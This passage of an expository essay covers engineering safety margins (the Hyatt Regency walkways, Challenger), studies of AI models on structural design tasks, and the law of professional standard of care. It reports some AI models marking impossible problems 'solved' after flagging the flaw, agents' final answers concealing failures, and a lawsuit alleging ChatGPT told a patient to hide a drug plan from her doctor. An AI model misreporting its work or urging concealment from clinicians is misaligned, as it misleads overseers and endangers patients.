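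The factors allow for scatter, such as an unusually heavy crowd, a weak batch of concrete or a formula that slightly underestimates a stress. They aren't meant to cover blunders, such as an engineer misunderstanding the *load path* (the route weight takes through a structure to the ground), or misuse, such as an owner turning an office into a warehouse. An annex to EN 1990 says the actual frequency of failure depends heavily on human error, which partial factors don't consider, so the 1 in 14,000 is not a forecast of how often structures will fail.

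EN 1990 deals with errors mainly by calling for quality control and for structures in which a local failure doesn't bring down everything else. SCIA lists some ways to design such structures, including tying members together and avoiding systems that can collapse without warning, but choosing among them still takes judgement.

### What engineers add

One habit is the *rough check by hand*. The column carries 150 kN before load factors, which average about 1.4, so the factored load should be near 210 kN. If a program reports 2,100, somebody has probably typed an extra zero. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who wrote about failures, argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) that the slide rule had forced engineers to make such checks. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so its user had to know roughly how big the answer should be. A computer also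 supplies the decimal point, which may be in the wrong place.

Engineers also leave *spare capacity* for changes that nobody has asked for yet. Suppose ten years later the owner wants new air-conditioning plant on the roof, which adds 20 kN of permanent load to the column. The factored load becomes 1.35 × 120 + 75 = 237 kN. A column sized for exactly 210 kN now fails the check, and strengthening it inside an occupied building would cost far more than a little extra concrete would have at the start.

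A third habit is suspicion of a design that only just passes. Such a design complies with the code, whose factors already allow for uncertainty. But an experienced checker who sees a column at 99.9% of its permitted load will wonder whether the designer chose the size well or reduced the assumed loads until the column passed. With so little margin, a small mistake in the calculation could also make the design non-compliant.

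Engineering judgement also includes knowing why a clause exists. Some earthquake codes require a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth, because short, deep beams tend to crack diagonally and fail suddenly, while longer ones bend first. An engineer who knows the reason will also worry about a case the beam clause doesn't cover, a half-height wall built tightly against a column. The wall stops the lower part of the column from bending, so an earthquake loads the upper part as if it were a short, deep member.

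The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Engineering judgement in the age of AI* describes this kind of knowledge as an understanding of how things are built, how contractors behave and what goes wrong in practice. Engineers acquire it by checking calculations, reviewing drawings and writing specifications under supervision, and the institution worries that juniors won't learn it if AI does those tasks. The institution is a professional body defending its members' expertise, and it doesn't measure how often judgement prevents failures.

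Some of the unwritten margin is simply waste. In 2014 Moynihan and Allwood examined more than 10,000 steel beams in 23 British buildings and found that the designs used, on average, less than half of the beams' capacity. Presumably few of those beams were oversized to allow for a heavier roof later. One reason for the excess was that using only a few beam sizes makes a building easier to design and put up. That may save labour, but it uses more steel and adds to carbon emissions.

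### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City opened in 1980 with three walkways hanging across its lobby. The second-floor walkway hung directly beneath the fourth-floor one. On the evening of 17 July 1981, both of them fell onto a crowded dance. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), 113 people died and 186 were injured. (Later accounts give 114 deaths.)

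In the original drawings, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. Each beam rested on a nut and washer on the rod. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam and held up the second-floor walkway. The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* says that the fabricator made the change to simplify assembly, and that the fabricator and the engineers later disputed what they had told each other. Stamps on the new drawings indicate that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all reviewed them.

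Call the load that each walkway puts on one rod *P*:

| Part | One long rod | Two short rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod between the roof and the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |
| Nut under the second-floor beam | P | P |

With one long rod, the fourth-floor nut holds up only the fourth-floor walkway, because the second-floor walkway's weight goes straight up the rod. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut beneath that beam holds up both walkways. The load in the upper rod is the same in both designs, so someone who checked only the rods would have found no difference.

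The investigators estimated from a videotape that 63 people were on the two walkways. They concluded that the load on the worst connection was only 31% of what a connection designed to the Kansas City code should have been able to bear, but the walkways as built could barely support their own weight. The walkways weighed about 8% more than the drawings implied, an error of the sort that a safety factor does cover. Poor materials and workmanship played no significant part in the collapse.

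Even with the original long rods, the connection would have been well below the legal minimum, with about 60% of the capacity expected under the code. That would still have been enough for the people there that night. The rods were too weak as well. Structure magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* gives the load that the code required for each upper rod as 40.7 kips, about 181 kN. The permitted load on the rods as built was only 93 kN, and even the stronger steel the designers had intended would have raised it only to 155 kN.

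The collapse is therefore a poor example of a gap in a code. The code already specified the load that the connection had to bear, and anyone who did the calculation would have seen that the connection could not bear it. The missing part was the competence that the code assumed, just as EN 1990 assumes that qualified people will do the design. A rough check would also have been enough, because an engineer who asked what was hanging from the nut would have counted two walkways. The Linda Hall Library's *Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* repeats the common remark that a first-year student could have spotted the flaw, and notes that the *Kansas City Star* worked it out within days. But it also points out that this was after the collapse, when everybody knew which nut to look at.

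Knowledge of building sites might have helped earlier. A designer who knew how fabricators work could have guessed that they would not want to handle a rod two storeys long and thread a nut up to the middle of it. She could then have drawn a simpler detail or warned them not to change this one, though a clause on the strength of connections would not require her to do either.

### Challenger and the safety factor of three

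Petroski also argued that a long run of successes can be dangerous, because engineers start to regard their margins as excessive and trim them until something fails. The space shuttle is an extreme case. Its two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On several flights, gas leaked past the rings or eroded them, but the shuttle came back each time. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, a joint on *Challenger* leaked. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

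Physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation's report, describes how officials had justified flying. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials divided one by a third and declared "a safety factor of three".

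Feynman objected that this wasn't a safety factor. A bridge with a safety factor of three should carry its expected load without damage, and the extra strength is there for unexpected loads or hidden flaws. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode. Nobody understood why they did, or why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out that the next erosion would be three times as deep.

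NASA did have a mathematical model of the erosion, which calculated its depth from the heat of the gas raised to the power 0.58. But engineers had chosen that exponent by fitting a curve to data from a similar material, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. That scatter alone meant that a ring that should have eroded by a third of its radius could have eroded by two-thirds. The model also did not account for the danger that gas could leak past a ring that had barely eroded.

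Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration's practice was to certify an engine for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failure, and it counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. In one of the shuttle's fuel pumps, blades had cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Officials defended this by citing one pump that had run for 3,800 seconds, more than twice the new limit, without a crack. But two other samples that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA later stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke completely. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them. But the old rule had counted cracks to provide a safety margin, and NASA dropped it without showing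 that the margin was still there.

He compared flying again after such warnings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He also thought managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". They put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published 1996) gives a different explanation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had expected to find that people broke rules under pressure, but she concluded that nobody was playing Russian roulette (see the passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Engineers and managers had analysed the damage, and their analysis and the successful flights that followed convinced them that flying was safe. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

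The cycle began when engineers found damage and the organisation formally recognised it as a possible danger. They studied it, often made a repair, and formally accepted the remaining risk. The shuttle flew and came back. The next time, they compared any damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each step was small, and people followed the prescribed procedures throughout. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers warned about the cold, but, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. In practice the engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous, whereas a procedure that required proof of safety would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

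Feynman and Vaughan agree on how the standard slipped. They disagree about how much the people involved were at fault, which affects the remedy. If managers were fooling themselves or others, more honest managers might have stopped the launch. If Vaughan is right, honest and careful people would probably have launched too. Her account fits the paperwork better, but it doesn't explain why the managers' estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower than the engineers'.

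On either account, experience made the insiders worse judges of the O-rings. An outsider with only the original design requirements would have seen that the rings weren't supposed to erode and asked why the shuttle was still flying. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition may explain why the insiders went wrong. Each safe return gave them very little information about how close the joints had come to failing, even though it looked like feedback that the joints were sound.

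### How well language models apply engineering codes

Engineers already use AI with their codes. The uses covered by the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* include finding codes and helping to design structural elements. Models have improved quickly. *AECBench* (2025) found that they were poor at interpreting tables in building codes and doing complex calculations. By March 2026, the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) rated the best models close to experts on questions from nine fields of engineering, though much smaller models did far worse.

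AI models are now good at reading design drawings. On *CivilCADBench* (2026), a test that uses sets of civil engineering drawings, OpenAI's GPT-6 models answered 90–95% of questions correctly. Changing a design is harder for them. One task was to lengthen a steel reinforcing bar in a bridge support from 3,430 to 5,042 mm and update everything that depended on it. GPT-6 Astra got three bars right, miscalculated a fourth, left a fifth unchanged and got the totals wrong.

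Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, tested AI agents on 85 realistic jobs, each with a folder of about 60 drawings, spreadsheets, emails and outdated revisions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 50.6% overall and 46.6% on the ten structural jobs. On the tasks the researchers built with AI's help, including all the structural ones, the items Claude delivered met an average of 91% of their requirements, but only 41.3% of the items met every requirement for safety and feasibility. The 41.3% figure matters more, because a column that fails one check in ten is still a bad column.

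Models can also be good at questioning a problem. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that each contained an impossible value, such as a load above the beam's collapse load, without warning them in the prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30, while the older Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only three.

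Three other recent models together missed 12 of 90, and in 11 of those cases the model flagged the flaw and solved a corrected version but still marked the original "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the warning, which an engineer would see in the full answer. *StructureClaw* (2026) likewise reports that checking the files agents produce reveals failures that their final answers do not show.

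These results weaken the claim that AI lacks engineers' common sense. A model that can spot an impossible gauge reading could very likely work out that a nut holds up two walkways, if it had the right drawings. The tests provide much less evidence about whether a model would notice a lack of spare capacity, because every impossible problem in them broke the laws of mechanics, and a column too weak to carry an air conditioner added later breaks neither those laws nor the building code.

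### The least material that the code allows

Suppose an engineer tells an assistant to use as little material as possible while complying with the code. The assistant then has to choose the design θ that minimises the amount of material, c(θ), among all the designs that pass every check. If removing material weakens the structure, the best design is one that would fail a check if any more were removed. For the column, that means a factored strength of 210 kN. A cautious engineer might have chosen 260 kN, but the code doesn't require the extra 50 kN, so the assistant would treat it as waste.

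The instruction implies that such an assistant would remove spare capacity that the code doesn't require. The same inference applies to ordinary optimisation software, or to a junior engineer who takes the instruction literally. But an assistant could also object, or mention that the owner might want room for changes. No study described here tested what an assistant does with a design that deliberately includes spare capacity for the future.

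*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing the effect. Their system has a language model propose beams, trusses and frames, checks them against limits from Chinese codes, and sends the results back to the model for revision. Over 44 cases, this raised the share of compliant designs from 56.8% to 98.6% and cut the material by 5.8%. The designs' average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues write that the system "trims the redundant margin while staying compliant".

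That is direct evidence that such a system can remove margin, but not evidence of harm. A safety factor of 6.7 is still very large, and the system also strengthened many designs that had been too weak. It maximised a score that combined safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability, rather than simply minimising material, and it had rules against cutting material when the safety score was low. The average safety score rose from 76.7 to 83.8, while the average safety factor fell.

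*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to use the least concrete. A language model chooses the general arrangement of a building, and an ordinary program then looks for the thinnest columns that pass the code checks. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% of the designs passed. Jiang and colleagues then applied checks that the system had not used during the search. Only 61% of the designs passed a simulated earthquake, 70% passed a wind test, 46% met the rule that a beam's span must be at least four times its depth, and 36% passed everything.

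Thick columns shorten the clear span of the beams between them, so thin columns were not the main cause of the last problem. When the researchers added the span rule to the search, the share of designs that passed every check rose to 45%, and the designs used less concrete on average. A written requirement is therefore easy to enforce, and enforcing it can even save material.

A comparison on 59 simpler cases is more suggestive. Search programs without a language model met the code as often as the full system, but only 19–31% of their designs passed the wind test, compared with 72% for the full system. The full system's designs used 5.7% more concrete, but they probably differed in layout too, so the extra concrete may not explain the higher pass rate. Still, the result shows that a design can satisfy every check in the search and fail a later test.

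The tests that researchers use to rank AI engineers can reward the same behaviour. For many of the design tasks in Han and colleagues' test, 40% of the score depends on meeting the requirements and 60% on how good the design is, which often means how cheap. A design that meets every requirement at the cost of an ordinary, unoptimised one gets:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

The cheapest possible compliant design scores 1. Han and colleagues' scoring is sensible, since clients pay for economical designs and a design that breaks a safety requirement gets no credit for its low cost. But unless the brief asks for spare capacity, a column sized to allow for a heavier roof scores no better than one that is too big because nobody optimised it. Moynihan and Allwood's half-used beams suggest that unintended excess is common, so an assistant that trimmed both kinds of column could save a great deal of steel.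 To keep the intentional reserves, it would need to know what the owner might do with the building, which neither the code nor the calculations record.

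## The legal standard of care and its relation to written protocols

The *standard of care* is the level of care that the law requires of a professional. A protocol may help a court work out that level, but it doesn't define it. After an accident, a court may therefore have to decide whether an engineer should have left more spare capacity than the code required, or whether a nurse should have done more than the ward sheet listed.

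What a protocol says, what practitioners usually do and what the law requires can all differ, though people often confuse them. The sheet on the surgical ward specifies a blood pressure reading every four hours. Suppose the night staff usually skip the two o'clock reading so that patients can sleep. If a man's upper figure has fallen from 150 to 98, the law would very probably require more than the sheet or the usual practice, because a competent nurse would check him again straight away.

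### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridged version of the 1932 judgment, reports that four other tows had taken shelter on the way after learning of the weather forecast. The two tugs missed the radio forecast because the only radios on board belonged to the crew and weren't working.

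Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though most tug owners didn't supply them, because a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts must in the end say what care is required.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand found no general custom about radios on tugs, and one company did equip its tugs with them. Lawyers are therefore slightly wrong when they cite the case, as they usually do, as one in which a whole industry's custom fell short. Hand's famous remark that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices went further than the case required. But it states the ordinary American rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care, though a jury may still find it inadequate.

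According to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024), legal scholars throughout the twentieth century agreed that American doctors, as an exception, set their own legal standard of care through their customary practice. Judges allowed this because they doubted that jurors could evaluate medicine and because they trusted doctors to put patients before profit. In 1985 the Arizona Supreme Court cited that trust as its reason for deferring to doctors but not to automotive engineers.

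### Accepted practice and logic

English courts defer to doctors through the *Bolam test*. John Bolam was a psychiatric patient who had electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and used little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, which carried a small risk. At the trial in 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would act differently. The jury found for the hospital.

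The test protects honest disagreement, but it could also protect a bad habit that enough respectable doctors share. The House of Lords addressed this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in a London hospital with breathing trouble. According to PolyU's summary of the case, his nurse called a very experienced nursing sister because he was wheezing badly and had turned very white. The sister contacted a doctor, who didn't come. Patrick recovered, but he had a second attack, and again no doctor came. Later his breathing failed, his heart stopped and he suffered catastrophic brain damage.

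Nobody disputed that a doctor should have come to see Patrick. But the doctor said that even if she had, she wouldn't have put a tube into his windpipe, the step that would have saved him. The case therefore depended on whether leaving him without a tube would also have been negligent, and the experts disagreed. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* gives the defence expert's view that Patrick's symptoms didn't suggest a progressive collapse and that the small risk of one didn't justify such an invasive procedure. The Lords found this view logical, and the family lost.

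The case is nevertheless famous for Lord Browne-Wilkinson's principle that a judge may reject expert opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. The principle didn't help the Bolithos, and he expected judges to apply it rarely. Under either version of the test, a protocol counts only as far as responsible doctors accept it and can give reasons for it.

### What the patient would want to know

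British judges had also applied the Bolam test, with some exceptions, to what doctors tell patients about risk. The UK Supreme Court ended that in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and diabetic, and diabetic mothers tend to have babies with broad shoulders. When she gave birth in 1999, there was a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would stick after his head emerged.

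Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because she thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small. She also believed that any woman told about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, and that this wasn't in women's interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes, and he developed cerebral palsy.

Experts for the health board thought it was reasonable for the doctor to have said nothing, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim. The Supreme Court reversed their decision. It held that identifying the risks of a treatment takes medical skill, but deciding which risks to run is up to the patient. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to tell the patient about any *material* risk. A risk counts as material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the same situation, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would matter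 to this particular patient. The judges cited an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye, which mattered more than usual because the patient was already blind in the other.

In this case, written guidance set a higher standard than many doctors met. In 1999 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, already had guidance broadly similar to its later advice to disclose serious risks even when they are very small. Nobody had mentioned the 1999 guidance in the Scottish courts.

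A protocol can list risks and their percentages, but a doctor can't tell from the list which of them will matter to a given patient. The UK Supreme Court said that the doctor has to find out by talking to the patient.

### What the American restatement changed

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes *restatements*, which summarise the law that courts have made. Judges often follow them but don't have to. In 2024 its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 defines the standard as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances.

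Under Section 5, a doctor is judged by what doctors regard as competent, rather than by what they usually do, as under the older rule. Suppose most doctors in a specialty agree that they should wash their hands between patients, but few of them do. Under the older rule, a doctor who didn't wash could defend himself by showing that most of his colleagues didn't either. Under Section 5 he couldn't, because he and those colleagues all fell short of what the profession itself regards as competent.

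Peters, who advised the drafters and supports the change, describes a fight over how much weight custom should keep. One draft included a presumption that custom set the standard, but the drafters removed it after lawyers who represent patients objected. According to the later comments, prevailing practice is usually competent.

He also argues that many courts had already moved away from custom as the standard. By 2000, about 40% of states used the language of reasonable care. Judges in other states often let experts say whether the care was acceptable without asking whether it was customary. The judges had little choice, since patients vary too much for there to be a custom for every case, and experts seldom know what share of doctors would have done the same.

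The change may take time to reach patients. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a medical journal article warning that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice. Hall, who helped write this restatement, concedes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that restatements have very limited power to modernise the law. Section 5 also stops well short of Hand's rule for tugs, because a jury still may not decide for itself that doctors in general should be more careful than they think necessary.

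### Guidelines as evidence

Courts usually treat a guideline as evidence of competent care, but seldom as conclusive evidence. Stewart and Peck write in *A Bridge Too Far* (2025) that no court has ever held a guideline to be the standard of care itself. In American courts a guideline is also hearsay, a statement by people who aren't in court to answer questions, so a lawyer normally needs an expert to introduce it.

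Section 6(b) of the restatement gives a guideline somewhat more weight when it helps the doctor. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) gives an example. An official American panel recommends a mammogram every two years for women at ordinary risk. A doctor tells such a patient that she doesn't need one every year, and 20 months after her last scan she is diagnosed with advanced breast cancer. The patient's expert testifies that yearly scans are better. Under Section 6(b), the doctor can answer with the panel's guideline without calling an expert on the standard of care. The jury may accept the guideline but doesn't have to.

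If the patient has no expert and only points out that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly scans, her case fails before the jury considers it.

Stewart and Peck, who represent injured patients, call this unfair because doctors can use guidelines to defend themselves but patients can't use them against doctors. Hall replies that the difference follows from the burden of proof. A patient has to show that the doctor met no acceptable standard. Following an acceptable guideline shows that the doctor met one, but departing from it doesn't show that she met none, because she may have been following another.

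That reasoning is sound if the guideline is acceptable, and Stewart and Peck are more persuasive when they attack this assumption. They point to guidelines that conflict with one another or were written by people with conflicts of interest. A federal appeals court rejected one set of guidelines because it thought the professional bodies behind them had written litigation policy to protect their members. Hall accepts that many guidelines are poor but says the same of experts whom lawyers hand-pick.

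### Two hard cases

Section 6(b) covers only guidelines that are relevant to the case, so it doesn't protect a professional who follows a protocol that plainly doesn't fit the patient. If the woman in Hall's example had told her doctor about a lump, the advice on screening every two years would be no defence, because it is meant for women with no sign of higher risk.

In a harder case, the protocol's words do fit. Suppose the ward nurse had read 98, seen that it was above 90 and come back four hours later to find the patient dying. She would have done exactly what the sheet required. But the family's lawyer would need only an experienced nurse to testify that any competent colleague would have compared the figure with the patient's usual one. Under the Bolam test, the hospital would have to find responsible nurses who would have waited and had a logical reason for waiting, and it probably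 couldn't. The law would expect the nurse to make the comparison, which was left off the sheet on the assumption that any competent nurse would make it.

The opposite case is a doctor who departs from a guideline. The international guideline suggests at least 2.4 litres of fluid for the 80 kg man with sepsis and heart failure. Suppose his doctor gives one litre, hears fluid in his lungs, stops and switches to drugs that raise blood pressure, and the man dies. Under the restatement, the departure alone wouldn't prove negligence. In England the doctor could point to the European society that suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg, which is good evidence that a responsible body of doctors would accept less.

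She would still have to explain her decision. His bad heart would be a weak reason, given the evidence that such patients may do no worse with the full dose. She would have a much stronger reason if she heard his lungs filling after the first litre, especially if she wrote it down at the time.

No rule guarantees these outcomes. A doctor can follow good guidelines that fit the patient and still lose in court. Hall mentions a trial over a blood test for prostate cancer in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that recommended using the test cautiously.

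### Experts and hindsight

In both cases the standard that matters is unwritten until an expert witness puts it into words, months or years after the event. Hall notes that these witnesses often have little to rely on beyond their own experience, and that courts generally don't require more.

A witness's testimony also depends on the question asked. In the Montgomery case, an obstetrician called by the family testified that it was contrary to proper practice not to mention the risk to the baby's shoulders. The health board's lawyer then asked whether he could criticise a doctor who told the patient that there were risks, that the baby didn't seem too big, and that they could turn to a caesarean if anything went wrong. The obstetrician said he could go along with that, provided the doctor asked whether the patient was happy with the decision. The trial judge relied partly on this answer when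 he rejected the claim.

Experts also know the outcome of the case they are judging. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Some read that the harm was temporary and others that it was permanent, in otherwise identical accounts. They rated the care "appropriate" about 30 percentage points less often when the harm was permanent. An expert who says that every competent nurse would have acted on 98 may be influenced by knowing that the patient died.

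This doesn't seem to make juries hard on doctors. Peters reports that patients win only about half of the cases that independent medical reviewers think they should win, and 10–20% of those the reviewers consider weak. Reviewers disagree with one another in 25–30% of cases, which is more often than patients win the weak ones. But reviewers usually know the outcome too, so comparing them with juries can't reveal a bias they share.

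### Warnings addressed to the prescriber

The law of drug warnings explicitly depends on a trained reader. Under the American *learned intermediary doctrine*, a drug company that adequately warns the prescriber has met its duty to warn, and the patient generally can't sue it for failing to warn her directly. Bexis (2026), who blogs for the defence side, finds support for the rule in every state. The reasoning is that a doctor, unlike the manufacturer, can adapt a general warning to the individual patient.

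Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, apply the doctrine to AI in two settings. When the software advises a doctor, the doctor still stands between the software and the patient, so the developer may be able to claim the same protection as a drug company. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) objects that this assumes the doctor can evaluate the advice. If a model invents a convincing chain of evidence, its developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the problem.

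Etkin and Joralemon conclude that when software advises a patient directly, with no intermediary, the reason for protecting the company no longer applies. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* raises the possibility that the AI itself acts as the intermediary. That would make sense only if the AI knew the patient as well as a prescriber should.

Etkin and Joralemon give the example of a patient on the blood pressure drug verapamil who asks whether she can take Paxlovid for Covid. One ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and her blood pressure could fall dangerously. In a study published in 2024, ChatGPT reported no interaction. A current assistant given the drug's label would very likely find the warning. But if the label advises prescribers to combine the drugs cautiously and monitor the patient, she still wouldn't know whether to take the tablets after reading an accurate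 quotation, because she can't follow that advice by herself.

Her doctor could be liable too, even if he never saw the answer. American safety rules already require clinicians to ask what a patient is taking. Etkin and Joralemon point out that this question may not reveal a drug she has stopped, or is thinking of starting, because a chatbot advised it. They suspect that failing to ask about AI advice may come to count as negligence, and they recommend adding one question about it when a patient arrives.

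### Following or overruling an assistant

Legal writing on professionals who use AI mostly treats the AI as a tool and leaves responsibility with the professional. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) likens a doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation to one who misreads a test. A 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry likewise gives the physician final responsibility for the diagnosis. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) questions whether this approach is still adequate. It considers a doctor who suspects an abnormality on a scan but drops the finding because the AI reports nothing.

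Courts have addressed lawyers' use of AI sooner than doctors'. In June 2025 the English High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that didn't exist, including 18 of the 45 citations in one case. The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. That is reasonable when checking means looking up a case. A doctor can look up a cited guideline to confirm that it contains the quoted sentence, but it is harder to confirm that nothing important is missing.

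A doctor could also lose the protection of Section 6(b) if an assistant omits part of a guideline. Suppose the assistant quotes a recommendation correctly but leaves out an exclusion two paragraphs later. A doctor who relies on that answer hasn't followed the guideline, so she probably couldn't use the guideline in her defence.

Ignoring AI also carries risks. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy's computer warned that a prescribed painkiller was unsafe for a customer with a recorded allergy. The pharmacist overrode the alert without telling her or her doctor, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn. Some scholars now expect that it could become negligent for doctors not to consult a good AI system, but *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) finds that no specialist standard for using AI yet exists in the European Union.

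*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If that is right, a doctor has a legal motive to defer to an AI assistant even when she has noticed something about the patient that it wasn't told. Doctors are also asking for protection from liability for AI's mistakes (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026). Protecting only those who followed the AI would give doctors more reason to defer to it.

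### Whether an AI system can owe a standard of care

A chatbot has no money or licence to lose, so the practical question is what standard its maker must meet. Section 5 compares a doctor with similar providers, but it isn't obvious whether a chatbot's peers are doctors, pharmacists or textbooks. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), American law has not settled the question for general-purpose systems that give advice on illicit drugs.

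A court can avoid deciding what a competent doctor would have said by treating the chatbot as a product and asking whether its design was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a claim about defective design. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the ruling.

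Other claimants want courts to judge chatbots more like professionals. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (2026) reports his claim that ChatGPT stopped recommending a doctor for his dizzy spells and told him they were not dangerous. He says he spent weeks in a recliner before going into hospital with a pulmonary embolism. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Guetta's *Don't Tell the Doctor* (2026, in Hebrew) describes another suit, in which parents allege that their daughter died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy drug, and that ChatGPT had told her to hide the plan from her doctor.

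An older pharmacy case may prove more useful for answers that are accurate but incomplete. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the pharmacy gave a customer a short list of a drug's side effects that left out a serious one. The highest court in Massachusetts held that he could reasonably have assumed the list was complete. By providing it, the pharmacy had taken on a duty to warn him properly, though it might have had no such duty if it had said nothing. A patient could just as reasonably assume that a fluent answer from an AI assistant is complete, but it is an open question whether courts will extend the rule to AI.

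## Local practice and departures from written procedure

*Local practice is* how people do the work in one place, including routines and workarounds that its written procedures don't record. A *workaround* gets past an obstacle, such as a faulty machine or a rule that doesn't fit, without removing it. Local practice on a ward might include night staff usually skipping the two o'clock blood pressure reading so that patients can sleep. A court will probably hear about such a habit only after somebody has come to harm, whereas safety researchers try to find out about it earlier.

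### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, distinguishes *work as imagined*, which is what people assume about how they or others should do a job, from *work as done*, which is what actually happens. Safety researchers now use this distinction widely, and Hollnagel traces it to French ergonomists of the 1950s.

People who design equipment, plan shifts or investigate accidents have to imagine other people's work and the conditions for it, for example that the equipment is in order and enough staff have turned up. Hollnagel thinks this is why nobody can prescribe work exactly. Makers of computer chips or medicines can come close, because they can afford to control the conditions very tightly, but he doubts that most other industries could or should.

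People who write procedures usually work away from where the procedures are used, and they finish writing before anyone follows them. Unlike someone who plans her own day and finds the plan's mistakes within hours, they may never learn what goes wrong. For example, whoever scheduled a 2 a.m. reading on a hospital ward may never have heard that it wakes patients.

Hollnagel rejects managers' traditional assumption that the plan is right and that any other way of doing the job is less effective. He wants organisations to learn what shapes the work and keep its variation "within acceptable limits". He doesn't want them simply to rewrite procedures to match whatever people do, because working conditions keep changing and the new version would soon be wrong too. His approach is sensible, but the article doesn't explain how to decide which limits are acceptable.

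He also regrets that organisations rarely look closely at how work is actually done until after an accident. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper he wrote with three colleagues, recommends studying what goes right as well as what goes wrong. It also recommends keeping most of the older methods for finding the causes of failures, because they still suit many accidents.

### When staff follow every rule

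In a *work-to-rule* protest, employees do exactly what the rules require. This is a rough natural experiment, because if the rules fully described the work, following them would change nothing.

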